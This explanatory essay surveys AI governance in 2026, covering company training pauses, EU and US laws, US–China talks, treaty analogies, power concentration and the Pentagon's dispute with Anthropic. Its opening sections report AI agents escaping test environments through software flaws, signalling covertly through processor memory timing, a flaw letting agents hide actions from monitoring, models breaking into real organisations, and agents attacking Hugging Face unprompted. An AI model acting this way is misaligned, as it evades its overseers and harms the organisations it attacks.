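OpenAI now trains these models on stored copies of web pages, without internet access, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*. During the pause, the company told teams of agents to try to escape, and some succeeded by exploiting previously unknown software flaws. In one experiment, agents in separate environments exchanged messages through tiny differences in the timing of a processor's memory.

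OpenAI says it has repaired the weaknesses, but outsiders have not confirmed all the repairs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reports that a review earlier in the year by two AI safety research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had found further flaws, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. METR and Redwood said they had not verified the repairs.

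In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, and in August it reported a partial pause. According to Reuters, OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

| When (2026) | Company | What it stopped | For how long |
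|---|---|---|---|
| July and August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| July and August | OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
| Summer | Anthropic | Outside tests of hacking ability and some riskier training | Several weeks |
| 20 September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
| Late September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date at the time of the report |

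These cases show that AI companies can pause despite competition. The companies gave up time and money, and OpenAI did so twice within three months. But each company acted alone, after an incident or a failed test, and decided for itself when to start again. The pauses were also short enough for the companies to tolerate. If followers are about six months behind, as Goldstein and Salib assume, an 11-day pause uses up about 6% of the lead. The pause requested in the 2023 letter would have used up all of it.

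### Calls to slow down together

A company that pauses alone may lose its place, so the obvious remedy is for all of them to slow down together. In 2026, the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* and an essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei both called for coordination. In the essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, a coordinated pace of progress across the industry, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators, the one step it could take alone.

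Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Musk wrote that Amodei was right. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and later that month promised never to "stifle" the technology.

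Two of the leading companies agreed to let outside evaluators monitor them, but they did not agree to limit how fast they develop AI. The evaluators could make a later agreement easier by showing each company what the others were doing. However, American competition law generally bars rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, so companies that wanted to slow down together would probably need the government's approval. Trump's answers suggest he was unlikely to give it.

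### What the law requires

The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Its AI Act requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, test a model, restrict it or order the developer to withdraw it from the European market, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue. The maximum fine for Anthropic would be about $2.4 billion, based on its latest annualised revenue.

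But the Act does not require a developer to get permission before training a model. The Commission's power over an American company comes mainly from its control of the European market, so a company could avoid much of that power by keeping a model for its own use or selling it elsewhere. In July the EU postponed separate rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring, until December 2027 or later.

California's law on frontier models took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who report dangers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic brings in as revenue in less than seven minutes.

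New York's RAISE Act will take effect in January 2027. The legislature originally passed a version that would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. The governor negotiated changes that brought the law closer to California's and cut the maximum fine to $3 million. Since August 2025, Illinois has banned offering therapy by AI without a licensed professional, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation, but the ban doesn't affect what companies train.

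The laws on frontier models also depend on training-compute thresholds that may soon exclude capable systems. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's law applies above 10²⁶. DeepSeek-V3.2 falls below both thresholds, although it is more capable than GPT-4. The European Commission can also designate a model below the EU threshold as posing systemic risks, but only if it knows about the model.

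The main federal measure is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.) The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to supervise safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. It may still make companies more careful, because an auditor who finds a problem creates a record that lawyers and legislators could later use.

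The Congress elected in November 2026 will not meet until January 2027, so it has not yet introduced any bills, but it could revive several proposals from the outgoing Congress. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, describes two by Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat from Arizona, meant to keep people responsible for military decisions as the armed forces adopt AI. A third, the MATCH Act, would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. None of the three would limit what American companies train. A stricter law may have some industry support, since OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September, but a company that helps write such rules may shape them to suit itself.

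### What did Trump and Xi agree?

A law in one country can't stop developers in another, so advocates of control hope for an agreement between the United States and China. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November.

The one definite result of the September summit was a channel for handling AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments announced it and promised faster work on military crisis communications. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to share good practice for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert,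 as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted.

Such a channel would be useful if one country feared that the other had launched a cyberattack when in fact an AI system had escaped. But a government can pass on only what it knows, and OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably behind the attack on Hugging Face until a week after it ended.

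Accounts of the Shenzhen meeting differ. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed that people "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no such agreement. It quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate more about AI risks and always keep AI under human control. The only agreement it records is to draw up an action plan for their relations. The White House had not published its own account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* analysed the meeting.

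China may have accepted the military principle without wanting to publicise it, or Bessent may have made Xi's general remark sound more specific than it was. The remark was not new, since Xi had already called for human control of AI in September, according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026). A clearer precedent is from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and both governments reported the agreement.

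Even Bessent's version is ambiguous. He first spoke of "any" military decision, then said only that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". A drone that chose and attacked a single truck on its own would break the broader rule but perhaps not the narrower one. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. In September, the United States had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones.

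Trump's statements are hard to reconcile. He told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate rules for safety, according to CNA. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that he called them "minimum guardrails" in an NBC interview and said he and Xi had not discussed what that meant. He may prefer rules agreed by two presidents to rules from an international body. At a news conference the next day he said, "Whoever wins SI wins," which is a poor starting point for an agreement to slow down.

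Chip policy makes further talks harder. The American rule on overseas data centres came out three days before the meeting, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that talks on AI safety had probably become less likely after a scandal over Nvidia chips that allegedly ended up in China. She thinks Chinese officials no longer know whom in Washington they can talk to.

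*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. The summit had not taken place by early December. No published account of their earlier meetings mentions a limit on training AI.

### Three treaties on other dangers

Rival states have limited dangerous technologies before. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in 1970, has been fairly successful. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within about a decade, but only nine have them today. Countries without the weapons promised not to build them and to accept inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. Bombs need enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and can be measured. American promises to defend allies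 such as Germany and Japan also gave them less reason to build their own bombs.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has not stopped every country determined to build nuclear weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea left in 2003. Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors until its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, after which they received wider powers. The treaty is also unequal, because five countries may keep their weapons as long as they negotiate in good faith about disarmament. An AI treaty that let today's leaders keep their best models and forbade everyone else to catch up would face the same complaint.

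The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which forbids countries to develop or possess biological weapons, shows how a ban can fail when nobody inspects for violations. The Soviet Union helped to write it and then secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. Talks on adding inspections collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft, partly because it thought inspections would miss cheating and expose companies' secrets. Governments and AI companies could raise the same objections to inspecting data centres.

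The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has been the most successful of the three. It required countries to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly the CFCs then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Every country has joined, and the world has stopped using almost 99% of these substances. A few companies made most CFCs, and they could sell substitutes instead. Rich countries paid poorer ones to switch, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Scientists could detect cheating by measuring gases in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned chemical were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese government acted against illegal producers.

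| Condition | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | CFCs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating needs something rare that inspectors can count | Yes, uranium or plutonium | No | Partly, because production needs factories | Yes for now, advanced chips |
| Outsiders can detect cheating | Often | Rarely | Yes, by sampling the air | Large data centres yes, research on methods hardly |
| Countries can do without the forbidden product | Yes, especially with allies' protection | Yes, most armies saw little use for it | Yes, with substitutes | Partly, since they could keep existing models |
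| Leading countries agree that limits would serve them | Yes, to stop others getting the bomb | Yes on paper | Yes | Not yet |

Frontier AI shares some of the features that make nuclear weapons controllable, including a physical input that few companies can make. Once somebody has published a model's weights or a better training method, it is more like biology, because a small group can copy and hide it. AI differs most from CFCs in its lack of substitutes. A manufacturer could replace a CFC with another gas and still sell refrigerators, but a company that gives up more capable AI has nothing equally valuable to sell instead. Existing models could provide many of AI's benefits, but investors are paying for much more.

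The biggest difference is what the leading governments want. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb, and worked together on the nuclear treaty in the middle of the Cold War. Earlier, after coming close to nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, they had set up a hotline within a year and signed a ban on most nuclear tests soon afterwards. The new channel for AI incidents could also lead to something stronger, especially if the same event frightened both governments. So far, the incidents have made companies pause but have not changed Trump's view that the United States must win.

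Agreements of this kind have also taken a long time. Chemists first warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol 13 years later. If the computing power needed for a given AI capability fell by two-thirds every year for 13 years, which is far from certain, the amount needed at the end would be about 1.6 million times smaller.

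## Would central control spread power or concentrate it?

A law or treaty that limits AI has to give some authority the power to enforce it. That authority would decide which systems companies may build, and the people running it could misuse this power, for instance by keeping the best models for themselves.

Two of Bernie Sanders's proposals for curbing AI companies would give the federal government large new powers while Donald Trump is president. Sanders wants the public to own half of every large AI company, partly because voting shares would let the government steer the companies, as the People's Policy Project (2026) explains. On 3 September 2026 he also called for an immediate pause and a permanent ban on superintelligence, writing that humanity's future cannot be left to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs", according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).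 Yet Sanders said he had no great confidence that Trump would do the right thing with public stakes in AI companies, Common Dreams (2026) reported.

But if no such authority can control AI, nobody can guarantee that its benefits will reach everyone, and the unelected heads of a few companies make the main decisions. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has said he is somewhat uncomfortable with this concentration of power, which happened "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Angelo, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*).

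Sharing AI's income and limiting dangerous systems are easier to handle separately, because they require different powers. A tax office that knows what a company earns can tax it without approving its training runs, and a safety inspector can examine those runs without owning shares in the company. A country could share AI's income widely without controlling what anyone builds, as long as it can tax the companies or their customers. Power is most concentrated if one office can distribute the income, limit which systems are built, and use the best models itself.

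### The case for spreading capability

Boaz Barak works on AI safety and accepts that AI is dangerous, but he thinks nobody should have a monopoly on intelligence. In *All Watched Over*, he warns that governments have often used real threats to take away people's freedom. Soviet spies were operating in the United States during the McCarthy period, and the National Security Agency was dealing with real terrorists when Edward Snowden revealed its mass surveillance. Barak thinks the loss of liberty wasn't worth it in either case. He credits America's success to its checks and balances, since not all its presidents were virtuous or brilliant.

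His examples are most convincing for harms that a society can survive and correct, such as the limited damage done by a spy ring. They are less convincing for an engineered virus, which nobody can recall once it has spread.

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, worries more about companies than about governments. His main example in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* is a policy that let Anthropic secretly make its product's answers worse for users who seemed to be training competing models. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained, but Konwinski objects that the company assumed the decision was its to make. He wants governments, philanthropists and companies to pay for a research commons where scientists could work on advanced AI without joining a private laboratory. More researchers could then find and correct mistakes,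 which he thinks is how medicine and aviation became safer.

Konwinski compares this to the internet, which grew quickly because its inventors let anyone build on it. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because although anyone can still publish a web page, a few companies run most of the search engines, social networks and cloud data centres that people use. He also admits that even a well-funded commons could not match the budgets of the largest AI companies.

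Ben Goertzel, a computer scientist who helped popularise the term artificial general intelligence, objected to Sanders's ownership plan in June 2026. He founded SingularityNET, a project to offer AI through a network that no single company or government controls. Anyone who wants such a network would see giving the federal government half of each company as only adding a powerful owner to systems that are already too centralised.

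Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a more direct answer to the dangers of wide access in his 2023 essay *My Techno-Optimism*. He called it "defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that protect people without giving anyone power over them, such as vaccines, more secure software and air filters. If most buildings had good air filters, a new virus would spread more slowly whoever had released it. This approach would reduce the need for central control, but somebody still has to pay for the filters, and there is little evidence yet that defences can keep up with AI.

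### What wide access leaves unequal

Spreading a model also spreads its dangerous capabilities, such as GLM-5.3's ability to write working attacks on software. Defenders can use the same model to find flaws, but they have to patch every computer, while an attacker needs only one unpatched computer. Defenders are probably at a greater disadvantage in biology, where developing and distributing a vaccine takes months.

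Giving everyone the same model does not give them equal power. If a company with 100,000 chips and a tenants' association with ten both run the same open-weight model, the company can run 10,000 times as many copies. It can use them to write to every legislator, search every contract and answer every lawsuit at once. Wide access helps the association a good deal compared with having no AI, but the association may still fall further behind the company.

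These objections apply to some forms of openness more than others. Researchers could inspect a model under supervision without anyone publishing its weights, and a public body could rent out computing power while refusing to run certain experiments. Both arrangements would spread some capability, but someone would still control access.

### One project or several?

Some people want to put the most advanced AI work into a single project. Companies in one project would not have to race one another, and governments would have fewer sites to guard and inspect. In November 2024 a commission that advises the American Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI, mainly so that the United States would build it first.

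Others want an international project, often called a "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory near Geneva. The phrase covers two very different plans. One is a shared laboratory for scientists who lack computing power, much like Konwinski's commons. The other is a monopoly, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023. Under their plan, one multinational consortium would develop the most advanced AI, and governments would ban everyone else from doing so.

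CERN is a good precedent only for the shared laboratory. Its founding treaty excludes military work and requires CERN to publish its results, and other countries are free to build their own particle accelerators. CERN is also small by AI industry standards. Anthropic spent about five times CERN's yearly budget on computing in the first half of 2026.

The closest precedent for an international monopoly failed. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, beginning with uranium mining. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs given up before the controls began. The two never agreed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. A country that led in AI would have the same reason to keep its models until the controls were working.

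Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought considered a narrower version of this question in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). A single project would end the race between Western companies, but it might alarm China and intensify the race between China and the West. It could have better security, but would also be a more attractive target for spies. They were more confident that it would concentrate power, because the companies would no longer compete with one another or act as a check on the government. They therefore tentatively concluded that merging the projects would be a mistake.

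A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose that each project has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe through an accident or theft, that these chances are independent, and that someone is more likely to seize power with AI if there is only one project.

| | One project | Five projects |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one accident or theft | 5% | 23% |
| Chance that somebody seizes power | 15% | 2% |
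| Chance of either | 19% | 24% |

With these made-up numbers, the single project is safer. If it had more than about a 20% chance of leading to a seizure of power, five projects would be safer. The answer also changes if government help makes all five projects more secure, or if competition makes them more careless. Nobody can measure these chances, so people's conclusions depend heavily on whether they are more afraid of accidents or of a seizure of power.

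The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests a compromise in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). Private companies would develop AGI under existing law, with government oversight, and sell shares to people and governments worldwide. He thinks this would be easier to arrange than a new international body, and that foreigners who owned shares in a company would have less reason to oppose the company. Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 shows the plan's main weakness. Many foreigners could buy shares, but the founders kept a majority of the votes, and people without savings got nothing.

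### The Pentagon against Anthropic

A dispute between Anthropic and the American military tested how much power a state has over an AI developer. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) began using a special version of Claude in March 2025. That July, it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

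That autumn the department demanded permission to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. It also argued that AI enables new kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would either label it a risk to the military's supply chain or force it to comply under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production. These threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to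 stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military.

The government's supporters argue that elected officials and the people who answer to them should decide how a country fights. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* adds that a supplier who can withhold or alter important technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche, quoted by MeriTalk, wrote that military authority does not belong to "a tech company". This is a strong argument, because nobody elected Amodei and a company with worse values could also put restrictions on a weapon. But while it supports the government's undisputed right to choose another supplier, it doesn't support punishing Anthropic in its dealings with everybody else.

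Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts, because the government had relied on two different laws.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Who must pose the risk under the law | An adversary | Any person |
| Result | For Anthropic | For the government, 2–1 |
| Main reason | The government was punishing criticism | Training Claude to refuse tasks can count as manipulating it |

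In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's freedom of speech and denied it a fair procedure. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models. Lin also found that Anthropic could not access Claude once it was running in military systems.

The appeals court in Washington considered a broader law, which covers anyone who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that training restrictions into Claude could count as manipulation, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). These judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but said the question depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed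 because, in her view, the law does not cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

Under the second ruling, the Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. Other agencies may still use it. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority's reading could apply to every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s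 Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The dispute shows that a large developer can refuse a powerful government and survive. Anthropic offered evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). But the Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.1% of Anthropic's latest annualised revenue. A start-up that depended on military contracts might have given in. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided whether the government can force a developer to remove restrictions from a model.

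Anthropic's survival doesn't protect the people it was worried about. Hegseth told the company that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and if one of them provides a model for surveillance, Anthropic's refusal makes little difference to the people being watched. Competition between developers can therefore protect a company from the state but also help the state get what that company refuses to provide. Only a law that binds the government would cover every supplier.

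The government has also controlled who may use a frontier model. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let companies and agencies use Anthropic's Mythos after a block, saying suitable safeguards were in place (Zimmermann, 2026, *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block*). The United States therefore already has some top-down control, and much of it can depend on one official's judgement.

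### National champions

Governments can also gain influence over companies by helping them. In November 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the Trump administration planned to name more than two dozen AI companies as "national champions" and help them expand abroad. The list would include Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, despite the court cases involving Anthropic. CNA's *Trump administration to name Nvidia, other AI firms as US 'national champions'* notes that Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

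In a related federal programme, the Commerce Department has already chosen 33 groups of companies, led by 19 firms, to sell American AI systems abroad, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. The programme's benefits include faster handling of export licences and help with federal financing, according to *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海* on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

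Such help may simply make American companies more competitive. But a company that needs a quick export licence has a reason not to criticise the officials who grant it, which would strengthen the government. Officials who have promoted a company abroad may also be reluctant to restrain it at home, which would strengthen the companies. The public could lose either way, because each side would have less reason to expose the other's mistakes.

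Shared ownership could have a similar effect, and critics of Sanders's plan include people with very different politics. In June, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned against government stakes, Ma (2026) reported. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (2026) don't completely oppose a public fund, but they prefer taxing the companies' energy use and having governments develop their own AI. Revenue from an energy tax would also grow with the industry, but the government would have no share price it might want to protect.

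### Designs for control without capture

An authority is captured when the people it is supposed to supervise, or the people who run it, use it for their own purposes. Several designs are meant to prevent this, and most have a longer track record outside AI than in it.

One way to keep central control from concentrating power is to divide the authority. In a 2025 follow-up to his essay, Buterin suggested an emergency brake under which large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed a permission every week. The same signatures would cover every chip, so the three bodies could not switch off one country's data centres and leave another's running. Nobody has built this system, and any one of the three could stop the world's AI by refusing to sign. There is more practical evidence from the American courts, where an independent judge overruled the president and the defense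 secretary. She temporarily blocked their measures in March, but her final ruling came six months after Trump's order.

Outside auditors are another safeguard, and an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how to make them more honest. Factories there used to choose and pay the firms that checked their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, Esther Duflo and colleagues instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. The auditors then reported far fewer false passes, and the factories polluted less (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). If AI companies choose and can dismiss their own evaluators, those evaluators have the same conflict of interest as the old auditors, and checking a model is also harder than measuring factory pollution.

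Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers should train AI agents to refuse illegal orders, even from a government. This could replace some of the protection that people now get from soldiers and officials who refuse to cooperate. But developers can't yet guarantee such obedience, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.1 Astra. The proposal also wouldn't have settled the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, because the Pentagon asked only for lawful uses and Anthropic objected that the law allows too much. For example, American agencies have bought people's location records from data brokers without a warrant.

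The public could also have seats on company boards. In large German companies, employees elect up to half of the supervisory board. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) found that German companies where workers had a third of the seats invested more than others but paid about the same wages. So a minority of seats probably does a company little harm but doesn't greatly change what it does. Even a majority may not be enough to control a company. OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days, after nearly all the employees threatened to leave.

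The economist Maximilian Kasy wants the public to choose what AI systems try to achieve. In an interview with the Stone Center (2025), he describes AI as software that maximizes or minimizes a number, such as clicks on advertisements, and says the important question is who picks the number. The law would first require anyone who runs an automated decision system to disclose its objective. The people it affects would then help set that objective, perhaps through councils of randomly chosen citizens. He expects discussions about what a local school or police force should aim for to cause less partisan conflict than arguments about AI in general.

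This fits a system that ranks loan applications or job candidates better than it fits a general-purpose agent. Developers train agents on many different tasks, and someone can know an agent's objective without knowing how the agent will pursue it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face although nobody had asked them to. Kasy dismisses the idea that AI could escape human control, so his plan does little to address that danger.

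Citizens' councils have a fairly good record. Kasy cites Ireland, where such bodies recommended same-sex marriage and legal abortion, and voters approved both in referendums, by 62% in 2015 and 66% in 2018. A third of the first body's members were politicians. Experiments with public input on AI have been weaker. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write rules for a model, but Anthropic decided what to do with the results. Governments can ignore citizens too. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, promised in 2019 to pass on the climate proposals of 150 randomly chosen citizens "without filter", then rejected some of them, and his government weakened many others.
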